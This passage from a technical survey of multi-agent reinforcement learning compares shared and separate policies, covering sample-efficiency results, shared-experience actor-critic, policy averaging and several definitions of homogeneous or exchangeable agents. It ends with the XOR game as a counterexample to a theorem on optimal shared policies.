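*Provably Efficient Federated Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) gives the same saving in terms of regret, the reward an agent loses while learning compared with the best policy. After $T$ steps, its bound on the average regret per agent is proportional to $\sqrt{T/M}$, so the loss per step is proportional to $1/\sqrt{TM}$. Although regret falls only with the square root of $M$, $M$ agents therefore reach a given loss per step in $1/M$ of the time one agent would need.

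The guarantee weakens when the agents' environments differ. *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) shows that the main variance terms still fall as agents join, but differences between their environments add an error that grows with those differences. None of these theorems covers agents that share an environment and affect one another, such as twenty robots on one floor.

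A smaller network might also need less data because it has fewer weights to fit. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?* (2026) accounts for this effect by counting shared weights only once. In its analysis, sharing lowers the constant factors but doesn't change how the amount of data needed grows with the structure of the task.

### Memory and computing time

Twenty separate policies have twenty times as many weights as one, but the extra memory hardly matters for small networks. *Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) reports 196,535 weights for five separate networks in a StarCraft task, or 39,307 each. At four bytes per weight, twenty such networks take up about 3 megabytes and a thousand about 157. The saving is mostly on the training machine, since each deployed robot stores one network whether or not the robots share a policy.

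Critics use more memory. Chu and Ye point out that the total number of weights in MADDPG's critics grows with the square of the number of agents, because each of the $N$ critics takes inputs from all $N$ agents. In their water-world task, where agents collect food and avoid poison, each agent contributes 213 observation values, including its label, and two action values. If all these values enter the critic's first layer, which has 500 units, two agents need 215,000 weights in that layer of each critic, or 430,000 in total. Twenty agents would need 2.15 million in each critic and 43 million in total, while a single shared critic would need only 2.15 million.

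Chu and Ye also list a learning speed "nearly N times faster" among the advantages of sharing. They don't derive this figure, and their experiments, with two and six agents, don't establish it. What they measured was training time, in a unit the paper doesn't state:

| Task | Agents | Separate networks | Shared policy and critic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water-world | 2 | 92,364 | 50,743 | 1.8 |
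| Carrying a package | 2 | 130,381 | 70,876 | 1.8 |
| Legs of a simulated ant | 6 | 221,195 | 57,657 | 3.8 |

The time fell because the program updated one policy and one critic at each iteration instead of $N$ of each. This saved computation but not experience. The shared network received no more updates than each separate network did, and the two methods ended with almost equal returns in water-world and the first ant task.

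Partial sharing saves less memory than full sharing. In one family of methods, each agent has its own mask, a list of settings that switch individual shared weights on or off. Kim and colleagues calculate that with 1,024 agents, such masks make up 99.9% of the model's total storage. Their more compact masks make up 14.8%, and full sharing with agent labels needs no masks.

### Shared and separate policies in experiments

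Some of the strongest evidence for sharing comes from an appendix in which Yu and colleagues compare their usual shared networks with a version where every unit has its own policy and critic. The table gives median win rates over six runs on ten StarCraft maps.

| Own units against enemy units | Agents | Shared | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of three types against 12 (MMM2) | 10 | 90.6% | 13.0% |
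| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 6 | 88.3% | 11.4% |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots against 3 stalkers, 6 zealots | 8 | 84.4% | 37.8% |
| 5 marines against 6 | 5 | 89.1% | 44.4% |
| 10 marines against 11 | 10 | 96.9% | 78.4% |
| 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 6 | 100% | 82.2% |
| 3 stalkers, 5 zealots on each side | 8 | 96.9% | 80.4% |
| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 3 | 100% | 93.8% |
| 2 stalkers, 3 zealots on each side | 5 | 100% | 99.1% |
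| 1 colossus, 3 stalkers, 5 zealots on each side | 9 | 100% | 99.1% |

The shared policy had a higher win rate on every map, even in the first battle, where the team mixes a medical transport with two kinds of soldier. But the advantage didn't depend simply on the number of agents. Sharing raised the win rate by less than one percentage point for a team of nine units, and by 77 points for six hydralisks. There is little room for a difference in the easiest battles, because both versions win nearly every time. The result for eight units against nine is uncertain, since the shared policy's win rate had a standard deviation of 34 points.

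These are win rates after training, so they don't measure how much more experience separate policies would have needed to catch up. Yu and colleagues also note that with pooling, the actual batch size grows with the number of agents. In a ten-unit battle, each update of the shared policy can draw on ten times as many decisions as an update of a separate one. Separate policies might have closed part of the gap with more episodes per update, but the simulator would have had to run longer.

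Newer comparisons show that the advantage depends on the task. Extra data from other agents is of little use if they are doing a different job. Kim and colleagues found that full sharing beat separate networks in SMACv2, a version of the StarCraft battles with more randomness, and in Level-Based Foraging, where agents collect food on a grid. They call these settings homogeneous because the best strategy has agents behaving alike, which does not require the agents to be interchangeable. Separate networks did better when each agent controlled a different part of one simulated robot's body, such as its front or hind legs. In *CocoRNA* (2026), where several agents design an RNA molecule together and each has its own sub-task, a shared policy did slightly worse than separate ones over six runs.

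### One discovery for every agent

Exploration can save more than a factor of $N$. Suppose a robot receives its first reward only after a long chain of lucky moves, and that each robot has a 1% chance per episode of completing the chain. A robot on its own needs 100 episodes on average. The chance that at least one of twenty robots succeeds in a given episode is

$$1-(1-0.01)^{20}\approx 0.18,$$

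so the fleet makes its first discovery after about 5.5 episodes. With separate policies, every robot has to make the discovery for itself, and the last of the twenty succeeds only after about 360 episodes on average. This calculation assumes that the robots explore independently, and it ignores the fact that a single success usually shifts a policy only a little.

When agents train separate policies, some improve sooner than others, and this gap can itself hold back learning. *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, reports this in simulated warehouses, where a robot that learned to deliver early took so many of the orders that the others rarely got a reward to learn from. In a hunting task that requires two predators at the prey, a competent predator earned nothing while its partners still wandered. Agents with a shared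 policy improve at the same time.

Random exploration also causes more disruption as the number of agents grows. If each of $N$ agents takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one does so at a given step is $1-(1-\varepsilon)^N$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and twenty agents, this is 64%. Mavroudis and colleagues warn that joint behaviour therefore often becomes inconsistent during exploration, and sharing the policy doesn't prevent this. A manoeuvre that needs all twenty robots would rarely be completed without at least one of them acting randomly.

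### Sharing experience without sharing weights

In 2020 Christianos and colleagues introduced shared-experience actor-critic (SEAC), which gives agents the benefit of shared data without restricting them to one policy. Each agent keeps its own policy and critic but trains on every agent's experience.

SEAC reweights robot 7's experience when robot 3 learns from it, because the two robots choose actions with different probabilities. Suppose robot 7 turns left at a junction with probability 0.5, and robot 3 with probability 0.2. In 100 visits, robot 7 records about 50 left turns, while robot 3 would have recorded about 20. SEAC gives each of robot 7's left turns an importance weight of $0.2/0.5=0.4$, so the 50 turns count as 20.

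In general, let $\pi_i$ be the policy of the agent that is learning and $\pi_k$ the policy of the agent that acted. For any quantity $f(a)$ that depends on the action,

$$\sum_a \pi_k(a\mid o)\,\frac{\pi_i(a\mid o)}{\pi_k(a\mid o)}\,f(a)=\sum_a\pi_i(a\mid o)\,f(a),$$

so the weighted average over agent $k$'s actions equals the average agent $i$ would have obtained from its own. Agent $i$ minimises the loss

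$$L_i=-\log\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)\,A_i-\lambda\sum_{k\neq i}\frac{\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)}{\pi_k(a_k\mid o_k)}\,\log\pi_i(a_k\mid o_k)\,A_{k}.$$

Both $A_i$ and $A_k$ come from agent $i$'s critic and measure how much better a step turned out than expected. The constant $\lambda$ sets how much other agents' experience counts. Christianos and colleagues used $\lambda=1$ and found that the exact value made little difference. If all the policies are identical, every weight is 1 and the formula reduces to ordinary pooling.

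The weights correct for the choice of action at the junction, but not for how often robot 7's earlier choices bring it there. They also become very large when agent $k$ takes an action that was unlikely under its own policy but is likely under agent $i$'s. SEAC therefore works best when the policies stay similar. In the warehouse run that Christianos and colleagues examined, most weights lay between 0.5 and 1.5.

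*Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* compares SEAC with separate policies, each trained on its own data, and with a single shared policy, over five runs of each task. Rewards were rare in every task. The table gives final average returns, and higher is better.

| Task | Agents | Separate, own data | One shared policy | SEAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catching prey | 3 | −0.04 | −0.04 | 1.93 |
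| Foraging, 15 × 15 grid | 3 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Cooperative foraging, 8 × 8 grid | 2 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Small warehouse | 4 | 40.10 | 36.79 | 45.11 |
| Large warehouse | 4 | 13.75 | 9.53 | 23.96 |

In tasks with two to four agents, SEAC needed up to 70% fewer training steps (a speedup of up to about 3.3 times) than the methods it was compared with, including the shared policy. In the warehouses, its returns began to rise after roughly $1/N$ of the steps that separate learners needed. This is closer to an $N$-fold saving than anything Chu and Ye measured, but it covers only the start of learning, and the teams were small.

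The shared policy also learned from every agent's data, but it scored below SEAC in every row and below the separate learners in both warehouses. Christianos and colleagues suggest that identical policies make it harder for agents to coordinate or to develop different behaviour. That explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it by itself. Agent labels may partly explain the contrast with the StarCraft battles, where Yu and colleagues included them in the agents' observations.

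SEAC reduces the number of samples needed but not the number of weights. Christianos (2022), in *Collaborative Training of Multiple Autonomous Agents*, lists its larger batches and its separate networks for each agent as drawbacks, and adds that it struggles when agents need very different policies. Each of $N$ agents trains on $N$ sequences, so twenty agents process 400 sequences per episode instead of 20. With the small teams in the experiments, this raised the running time by less than 3%. *Comparative Study of Multi-Agent Actor-Critic Algorithms in Parameterized Action Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extended three single-agent actor-critic methods to learn from shared experience, and found that moderate numbers of agents gave a good balance between performance and computation. One of the three methods benefited more than the others.

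### When averaging policies slows the search

Agents without a central trainer can imitate parameter sharing by exchanging weights. Each agent updates its own policy, then replaces its weights with an average of its own and other agents'. Chen, Li and Zhang (2022) developed such a method in *Communication-Efficient Actor-Critic Methods for Homogeneous Markov Games*. *Networked Agents in the Dark* (2025) describes the method's purpose as reproducing parameter sharing with as few rounds of communication as possible.

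Chen and colleagues tested policy averaging with teams of 15 and 30 simulated agents that had to cover landmarks, push a large ball or catch prey. Averaging always helped when the agents communicated sparingly, but it sometimes hurt when every agent communicated with every other, most clearly in the prey-catching task. On a toy problem, averaging sped up learning only slightly.

Chen and colleagues suggest that averaging speeds up convergence but reduces exploration, so the team settles on a worse local optimum. Agents with different weights try different things, and averaging removes those differences before the agents have found out which are useful. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments don't measure exploration directly. Chen and colleagues also prove that in games of this kind, when every agent observes the full state, the best shared policy is as good as the best separate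 ones. If that result applies here, the harm came from how the agents searched, not from a lack of good shared policies. Another experiment is consistent with this explanation. In the hunting task with 15 agents, a program that learned when to average, and did so about 95% less often, beat averaging with everyone all the time.

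## What makes agents statistically identical

Papers call agents homogeneous under several different conditions, and a team can meet one without meeting another. Most of these conditions describe what happens when two agents swap places, but they differ in what the agents must swap.

### Four definitions

The weakest definition of homogeneous agents, used by Yu and colleagues, requires only that they have the same observation and action spaces. One network then fits every agent, but the same action can have different effects depending on the agent. For example, two robots can have the same five actions even if one drives twice as fast as the other. Yu and colleagues therefore count StarCraft teams as homogeneous even when they mix stalkers, which shoot, with zealots, which fight at close range.

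Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) use a stricter definition in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They call agents homogeneous if any reordering of them leaves the behaviour of the game unchanged. By their definition, the agents must have identical action spaces, observation spaces and reward functions, and the transition function must be symmetric in their actions.

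The formal definition doesn't quite capture the idea that identical agents are interchangeable. Suppose robot 4 faces a wall and robot 11 faces an open aisle, and one drives forward while the other waits. Swapping only their actions changes what happens next, even if the robots are identical. Requiring identical reward functions also gives every robot the same reward, which rules out individual rewards. To capture the idea, the definition has to swap the robots' positions and rewards as well as their actions.

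Chen and colleagues do this in their definition of a homogeneous Markov game, which assumes that every agent observes the full state. Let $M$ be any reordering of the agents. The game is homogeneous if it meets three conditions:

1. All agents have the same set of actions. The state splits into local states, $s=(s^1,\dots,s^N)$, and all agents have the same set of possible local states.
2. Reordering the local states and actions reorders the results in the same way:
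$$P(Ms'\mid Ms,Ma)=P(s'\mid s,a),\qquad R(Ms,Ma)=M\,R(s,a),$$
where $R$ is the list of the agents' rewards.
3. Each agent $i$ has a one-to-one function $o^i$ that turns the full state into an observation from a common set, and reordering the local states reorders the observations:
$$\big(o^1(Ms),\dots,o^N(Ms)\big)=M\big(o^1(s),\dots,o^N(s)\big).$$

In the warehouse, the second condition means that if robots 4 and 11 swap positions, loads and actions, their next positions and rewards also swap, and nothing changes for the other eighteen. The third condition excludes a shared overhead map that lists robot 1's position, then robot 2's, and so on, because every robot would receive the same list with no way to identify its own entry. Each robot needs a description from its own point of view, such as its own position followed by the positions of the others relative to it.

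Read literally, the third condition is too strict for three or more agents. If robots 2 and 3 trade places, the reordering rule requires robot 1's observation to stay the same, but a one-to-one function must give a different observation because the state has changed. Chen and colleagues' three-agent illustration has this problem, since each agent observes the symbols around it but not which agent stands behind each symbol. A workable reading is that each observation reveals the full state except for the names of the other agents.

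Chen and colleagues count a football team without its goalkeeper as homogeneous. They also count traffic made up of one type of vehicle, even though the drivers need not cooperate. A StarCraft team qualifies only if all its units are of one type, so a team of three stalkers and five zealots does not, although Yu and colleagues count it as homogeneous.

The fourth definition comes from team theory, the study of decision-makers who share a goal but not all their information. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, call a team exchangeable if its expected cost stays the same under every permutation of the members' policies. In terms of the expected return, this means

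$$J(\pi_{\sigma(1)},\dots,\pi_{\sigma(N)})=J(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_N)\quad\text{for every permutation }\sigma .$$

Here the robots stay where they are and swap only their software. The result of the swap depends on how episodes start as well as on the rules, whereas the definition of a homogeneous Markov game doesn't restrict the start. But an exchangeable team may have differences in its rules that never affect the expected return, so neither of the last two definitions implies the other.

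The term "exchangeable" comes from probability theory, where random variables are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. Suppose a mechanic randomly assigns ten fast and ten slow motors to twenty robots, one each. Each robot has a fast motor with probability 1/2, but if robot 1 has a fast motor, the probability for robot 2 falls to 9/19. The motor assignments are therefore not independent, but they are exchangeable because reordering the robots doesn't change the joint distribution.

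Robots can be statistically identical one at a time without being exchangeable as a team. Suppose a coin toss sends robots 1 and 2 together to one of two halls, and robot 3 to the other. Every robot has a 50% chance of working in either hall, but only robots 1 and 2 ever share a hall. If two robots in the same hall need different habits to avoid collisions, those habits must go to robots 1 and 2.

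### The same before the draw

Agents can differ in body and starting place and still play a symmetric game, if their policies are fixed before anyone knows which agent will get which body and starting place. Emmons and colleagues call this the veil of ignorance, after the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose for a society if they didn't know their place in it.

The argument is easiest to follow with two robots. Let $x$ and $y$ be the situations they draw, including their starting places and abilities, and let $P(x,y)$ be the probability that the first robot draws $x$ and the second draws $y$. Let $G$ be the team's expected return once each situation has been paired with a policy. If the rules treat the robots alike, $G$ depends on the two pairs but not on which robot has which pair. Then

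$$\begin{aligned}
J(\pi_2,\pi_1)&=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,G\big((\pi_2,x),(\pi_1,y)\big)\\
&=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,G\big((\pi_1,y),(\pi_2,x)\big)\\
&=\sum_{x,y}P(y,x)\,G\big((\pi_1,y),(\pi_2,x)\big)=J(\pi_1,\pi_2).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line reorders the pairs. The third requires $P(x,y)=P(y,x)$, meaning that the draws are exchangeable. The argument does not require the two robots to end up in the same situation.

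Emmons and colleagues illustrate this with taxis in a town that has a residential area on one side and a business area on the other. The town is not symmetric, but two identical taxis with the same starting conditions can swap plans without changing the result. Real taxis can't start from the same spot, but they only need the same distribution of starting spots. If each taxi's abilities are also drawn from the same distribution, the game is symmetric even when the taxis end up with different abilities.

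They also work through a small example in which two robots reach a resource that only one can use. The resource is worth 6 to a robot whose need is high and 4 to a robot whose need is low. Both levels are equally likely, and each robot knows only its own. Each robot acts cautiously or aggressively. If both are cautious, one of them gets the resource at random. If only one is aggressive, that robot gets it. If both are aggressive, they destroy it. The team's payoff is the value of the resource to whichever robot gets it.

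In the best shared policy, a robot with low need is always cautious, and a robot with high need is aggressive with some probability $p$. The expected payoff is

$$\tfrac14\cdot 4+\tfrac12(5+p)+\tfrac14\cdot 6(1-p^2)=5+\tfrac{p}{2}-\tfrac{3p^2}{2},$$

which is highest at $p=1/6$, where it equals about 5.04. (The paper gives 4.28, but that can't be right, because two robots that are always cautious average 5.) The robots would do better with different policies. If only robot 1 is ever aggressive, and only when its need is high, the average is 5.25. The game is symmetric because it doesn't matter which robot gets the bolder policy, but symmetry alone doesn't make a shared policy the best choice.

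### Types, supertypes and partial symmetry

Vadori and colleagues build the draw into the model. At the start of each episode, agent $i$ receives a type $\lambda_i$, which stays fixed until the episode ends. The environment draws it from a distribution $p_{\Lambda_i}$, whose parameters $\Lambda_i$ make up the agent's supertype. If a robot's type is its battery capacity today, its supertype might be the mean and spread of the capacities its supplier delivers. The shared policy takes the type as an input:

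$$\lambda_i\sim p_{\Lambda_i},\qquad a_i\sim\pi(\,\cdot\mid s_i,\lambda_i).$$

This is equivalent to adding the type to the agent's local state. Vadori and colleagues also assume that the rules are the same for every agent once types are included in the state. An agent's reward must not depend on the order of the other agents, and permuting all the agents' states, actions and types must permute the next states in the same way. Two agents with the same supertype and policy then have the same expected return, even though their types may differ in every episode.

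Agents with different supertypes are not statistically identical, but one policy can still serve them if their types give it enough information. In the market simulations of Vadori and colleagues, a merchant's supertype contains its probabilities of being connected to customers and the parameters of its risk aversion. Agent labels are the extreme case, where each agent has its own supertype and only one possible type, its number.

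Supertypes also reduce the number of quantities a modeller has to estimate. In *Learning and Calibrating Heterogeneous Bounded Rational Market Behaviour with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Evans and Ganesh (2024) simulate people with different levels of strategic skill. Each agent pays a penalty for departing from its habitual behaviour, so an agent with a large penalty mostly follows habit, while one with a penalty near zero looks for the best action. They draw the penalties from a normal distribution and feed them to one shared policy. For 100 agents, they have to fit only the mean and spread of that distribution instead of 100 penalties. The shared policy can also interpolate between the penalties it was trained on, whereas separate policies would need new training for each new penalty.

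If ten robots have batteries from one supplier and ten other robots have batteries from another, the robots are interchangeable within each group but not across groups. Emmons and colleagues describe such partial symmetry with orbits. A symmetry is a permutation of the players that permutes their expected payoffs in the same way, and a player's orbit is the set of players that symmetries can map it to. In a totally symmetric game, every permutation is a symmetry and all players are in one orbit. Here, each group of robots is an orbit, and a symmetric plan gives each orbit its own policy.

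Players in the same orbit are not always exchangeable. Suppose four robots stand at the corners of a square and each picks radio channel A or B. The team earns a point for each pair of neighbours on different channels. Moving every policy one corner clockwise never changes the score, so all four robots are in one orbit. But the choices A, B, A, B earn 4 points, and swapping only the first two gives B, A, A, B, which earns 2, so the robots are not exchangeable.

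A designer can also use only some of the symmetries. Turning the square halfway round puts opposite robots in the same orbit but leaves neighbours in different ones, so one opposite pair can use channel A and the other channel B, which earns 4 points. If all four robots must use one policy without labels, the best they can do is toss coins, which earns 2 points on average.

### Four robot fleets

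Applying the definitions to four fleets shows where they disagree. The column for homogeneous Markov games assumes that every robot observes the whole floor from its own point of view.

| Fleet | Same observations and actions | Rules unchanged by reordering | Homogeneous Markov game | Exchangeable team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical robots, random starts | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Identical robots, each starting from its own fixed depot | yes | yes | yes | no |
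| Battery size drawn at random for each robot | yes | if battery size is part of the state | if battery size is part of the state and all robots observe it | yes |
| Robots 1 to 10 fast, 11 to 20 slow | yes | no | no | no |

The first fleet satisfies every definition if every assignment of robots to starting places is equally likely. But with ordinary short-range sensors, it is not a homogeneous Markov game, because no robot observes the full state. Chen and colleagues depart from their own definition in the same way when they limit each simulated agent to its ten nearest neighbors.

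The second fleet has symmetric rules but asymmetric starting positions. If robot 4 always leaves from the north depot and robot 11 from the south, swapping their policies can change the return, since one policy may work well only in the north. Assigning the robots to depots at random every morning would make the fleet exchangeable.

The third fleet is exchangeable whether or not the robots can observe their batteries, because each is equally likely to draw a large one. The definition of a homogeneous Markov game is stricter here, because a hidden battery size violates its third condition.

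Chen and colleagues list a team like the fourth fleet, with half the agents small and fast and half big and slow, as a game that is not homogeneous. But whether the game is homogeneous depends on how the modeller defines the state. If each robot's local state includes its speed, then swapping the states of robots 4 and 11 also swaps their speeds. The rules become symmetric, and all three conditions can hold. The fleet is still not exchangeable, because robot 4 starts every episode fast and robot 11 starts every episode slow. Rewriting the state can't change that, but shuffling the motors among the robots before each episode would make the fleet exchangeable.

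### What a hidden type costs

Exchangeability doesn't guarantee that a policy has the information it needs. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be one of two types. The first type has to turn left to earn 1 point and the second has to turn right, while the wrong turn earns nothing. A policy that can't observe the type and turns left with probability $q$ earns

$$\tfrac12 q+\tfrac12(1-q)=\tfrac12$$

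on average, whatever $q$ is. A policy that observes the type earns 1. If 80% of robots had the first type, the blind policy could earn 0.8 by always turning left, but robots of the second type would then never earn anything.

Whether separate policies would help depends on how long the types last. The table gives the best average score for two cases, one where the environment draws new types for every episode and one where half the robots permanently have each type.

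| Policy | New types every episode | Permanent types |
|---|---|---|
| Shared, no extra input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared, with agent label | 0.5 | 1 |
| Separate policies, type hidden | 0.5 | 1 |
| Shared, with type as input | 1 | 1 |

When types are permanent, robot 4's number reveals its type, and a separate policy for robot 4 can learn the right turn by trial and error. When types change every episode, neither the number nor a separate policy helps, because robot 4 needs to turn left in some episodes and right in others. Sharing therefore doesn't cause the loss in that column.

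A robot whose policy has memory can sometimes infer its type from its rewards. If it makes ten such turns in an episode and observes each reward, it has to guess only once. It earns 0.5 points on average for the first turn and 1 for each of the other nine, or 0.95 per turn. The loss in reward is also small when the best action hardly depends on the type. In the example with the contested resource, robots that couldn't observe their own need would always be cautious and earn 5 instead of 5.04.

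### Measuring how different agents are

The definitions determine only whether agents are identical, but a designer may also want to know how much they differ. In *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hu, Pu and colleagues (2026) distinguish five kinds of difference and propose a distance to measure each.

| Kind | What differs between two agents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | what they observe in a given state | one robot has a longer sensor range |
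| Response transition | how their own state changes | one robot drives faster |
| Effect transition | how they change the rest of the environment | one robot pushes obstacles aside |
| Objective | their rewards | one robot earns points for packing, another for restocking |
| Policy | how they act on a given observation | one robot keeps left, another keeps right |

Each kind has a function $F$ that gives a distribution of outcomes for each input $x$. For the response transition, the input is the state and joint action, and the outcome is the agent's own next state. The distance between agents $i$ and $j$ is

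$$d^F_{ij}=\int D\big[F_i(\cdot\mid x),F_j(\cdot\mid x)\big]\,p(x)\,dx ,$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and $p(x)$ is how often the input $x$ occurs. Hu and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance for $D$, which is how far one has to move probability, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose a fast robot moves two squares when it drives forward and a slow one moves one square. Their outcomes differ by one square for that action and are identical for all others. If driving forward makes up 40% of the recorded steps, the distance is 0.4. In a crowded warehouse where robots can drive forward in only 10% of steps, the distance between the same two robots is 0.1. Two robots that differ only in their batteries have a distance of zero if no recorded shift is long enough to drain either one.

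The comparison also has to put the two robots in the same position. The formula for response transitions uses the same overall state and joint action for both robots. Taken literally, it makes identical robots in different aisles count as different, because their next positions differ. Swapping only the actions in Terry and colleagues' definition causes the same problem.

In practice, nobody can list every possible input, and the functions are often unknown. Hu and colleagues therefore collect samples during training and fit a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network that represents each agent's outcomes as a simple distribution. They measure the distances between these distributions and average them over the samples. To capture all differences in the environment at once, they train the network to predict an agent's next state, next observation and reward from its own current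 state and action. They call the resulting distance between agents the meta-transition distance.

The experiments used two groups of two agents that had to move to landmarks. In six versions of the task, the groups differed in the order of their observations, their top speed, whether they attracted or repelled nearby objects, their target landmarks, or several of these at once. The method detected each difference. The meta-transition distance was much smaller within groups than between them, and it grew as the groups differed in more ways. It also gave consistent results whether the agents all shared one policy or had separate ones. A distance between policies can't detect these differences under full sharing without labels, because it is always zero, however different the agents are.

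The StarCraft results are harder to interpret. On two difficult maps with mixed units, the distances closely matched the unit types. On two easier maps, including one where three stalkers and five zealots fight an identical force, they often didn't. Teams with only one type of unit also developed measurable differences. Hu and colleagues conclude that differences between agents depend on how they interact with the environment as well as on their built-in abilities. But a large distance may reflect the roles that units took during training rather than a difference in their abilities. A marine that usually fights at the front will get different results from the same move than one that stays at the back, because the enemies around it are different and its own state doesn't include them.

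A small distance does not prove that agents are identical, because it covers only the sampled situations. When the network has to learn the agents' functions from data, even identical agents usually have a distance slightly above zero, so a designer who wants to group agents by distance must choose a threshold. The number of pairs to compare also grows with the square of the number of agents, from 190 for twenty robots to 499,500 for a thousand.

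## When the best shared policy matches the best separate policies

Identical agents sometimes do better with different policies. In the example with the contested resource, two exchangeable robots earned 5.04 with the best shared policy and 5.25 when only one of them was ever aggressive. In some games this gap is zero, while in others sharing loses almost all of the return. The shared policies compared here have no agent label, because a label would let one network act like $N$ separate policies.

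### The theorem for homogeneous Markov games

Chen and colleagues wanted to give parameter sharing a theoretical justification that didn't depend on approximating the team by a large population. Their theorem covers homogeneous Markov games, in which every agent observes the full state from its own point of view, and reordering the agents' local states and actions simply reorders what happens next. The team tries to maximise the average of the agents' rewards. The theorem says that

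$$\max_{\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N}J(\pi^1,\dots,\pi^N)=\max_{\pi}J(\pi,\dots,\pi).$$

On the left, each agent may have any policy. On the right, all agents use the same policy, each applying it to its own observation.

The proof has four steps:

1. Each observation function is one-to-one, so an agent can work out the full state from its observation. Any policy that acts on states can therefore be rewritten as a policy that acts on observations, and nothing is lost.
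2. Take any state $s$ and any two agents $i$ and $j$, and let $Ms$ be the state in which those two have traded places. The rules treat $s$ and $Ms$ alike. The proof concludes that there is an optimal joint policy in which agent $i$ does in $s$ what agent $j$ does in $Ms$:
$$\pi_*^i(\cdot\mid s)=\pi_*^j(\cdot\mid Ms).$$
3. Agent $i$ observes in $s$ exactly what agent $j$ observes in $Ms$. The two agents therefore respond to this observation in the same way.
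4. The argument works for every state and every pair of agents, so all agents have the same policy.

In the warehouse, suppose robot 4 is north of a junction, robot 11 is east of it, and it is best for the northern robot to go first. If the robots trade places, robot 11 should go first. Both robots can therefore follow the rule "go first if you are north of the junction" without knowing their own numbers.

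### A game that meets the conditions and contradicts the theorem

The second step has a gap, which shows up in what Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022) call the XOR game in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two agents each make a single choice between actions 0 and 1. The team gets a reward of 1 if the actions differ and 0 if they are the same.

With separate policies, one agent always plays 0, the other always plays 1, and the team always earns 1. With a shared policy, both agents play 0 with the same probability $p$, and they choose independently. The expected payoff is

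$$p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p),$$

which is highest at $p=0.5$, where it equals 0.5. Sharing therefore loses half the return.

To check whether this is a homogeneous Markov game, give both agents the same local state $x$, so that the only state is $s=(x,x)$, and go through the three conditions:

1. Both agents have the actions 0 and 1, and both have the same set of local states, which contains only $x$.
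2. Swapping the agents turns the actions $(0,1)$ into $(1,0)$, and both agents still get 1. The actions $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ stay as they were and still pay 0. The game ends after one move in every case.
3. There is one state and one observation, so each observation function is one-to-one. Swapping the agents leaves both observations unchanged, as the condition requires.

The game meets all three conditions, so the theorem implies that the best shared policy earns 1, which is false.

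The error is in the second step of the proof. When both agents have the same local state, swapping them changes nothing, so $Ms=s$ and the equation becomes

$$\pi_*^1(\cdot\mid s)=\pi_*^2(\cdot\mid s).$$

This means that the two agents act alike in $s$, which the proof was supposed to establish. The symmetry of the rules guarantees that if $(0,1)$ is an optimal pair of actions, then $(1,0)$ is optimal too, but not that some optimal pair stays the same when the agents swap. Chen and colleagues illustrate their proof with three agents, one on the left, one in the middle and one on the right. No two of them can be in the same local state, so the problem doesn't arise in their example.

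The theorem becomes true if we add the condition that no two agents are ever in the same local state. To prove this, we group states that are reorderings of one another, pick one state from each group, and find an optimal joint action for it. In every other state of the group, we give each agent the action that went with its local state in the picked one. There is exactly one way to do this because the local states all differ. The rules are the same for reordered states, so the copied actions are also optimal. Each agent's action now depends on its own local state and the local states of the others, but not on any agent's number, so a single policy can produce it.

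If two agents are tied, the optimal joint action may give them different actions, which no shared policy can reliably reproduce. A tie is harmless when the agents should do the same thing. For example, if the XOR game gave a reward of 1 for equal actions, a shared policy that always played 0 would be optimal.

The XOR game is also a problem for methods based on $Q$-values. A shared $Q$-network assigns the same values to both agents, so if each takes the action with the higher value, both choose the same one and earn 0. Separate networks don't fully solve the problem. Many cooperative methods combine the agents' individual $Q$-values into a team $Q$-value so that the best joint action always consists of each agent's own best action. Fu and colleagues prove that no such method can represent the payoffs of the XOR game. If agent 1's $Q$-value is higher for action 0, then $(1,0)$ gets a lower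 team value than the best joint action, although it pays 1. If each agent's two actions have equal $Q$-values, all four joint actions get the same team value. But they also prove that separate policies trained by policy gradient can reach an optimum.

### Why exact ties are rare

Exact ties hardly ever occur when local states are continuous. Chen and colleagues' main example is Cooperative Navigation, in which $N$ simulated agents spread out to cover $N$ landmarks. An agent's local state includes its position and velocity in the plane. If the starting positions are drawn independently from a continuous distribution, two agents start at the same point with probability zero. In a warehouse where each square holds at most one robot, two robots can't be tied either if the local state includes the robot's square.

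When ties do occur, they may be brief. Suppose two agents play the XOR game repeatedly and observe each other's last action. Under a shared policy, they can toss coins to choose their actions until those actions differ, and then each can repeat its last action. On average, their actions match once before they differ, so the pair earns about 99 points over 100 rounds instead of 100.

Near-ties can still be a practical problem. Suppose two robots stand side by side in the XOR game and the shared policy should make the left one play 0 and the right one play 1. The policy then has to change abruptly as a robot moves from just left of its partner to just right of it. Neural networks usually respond smoothly to small changes in their input. If the network gives the left robot a 60% chance of playing 0 and the right robot a 40% chance, the team earns

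$$0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.4=0.52,$$

which is hardly better than tossing coins. At 90% and 10% it earns 0.82.

Limited sensors create another kind of tie, because two robots in different places can receive the same observation. For example, two robots in identical empty aisles may need to act differently because only one should head for the single open order. The theorem doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that every agent observes the full state.

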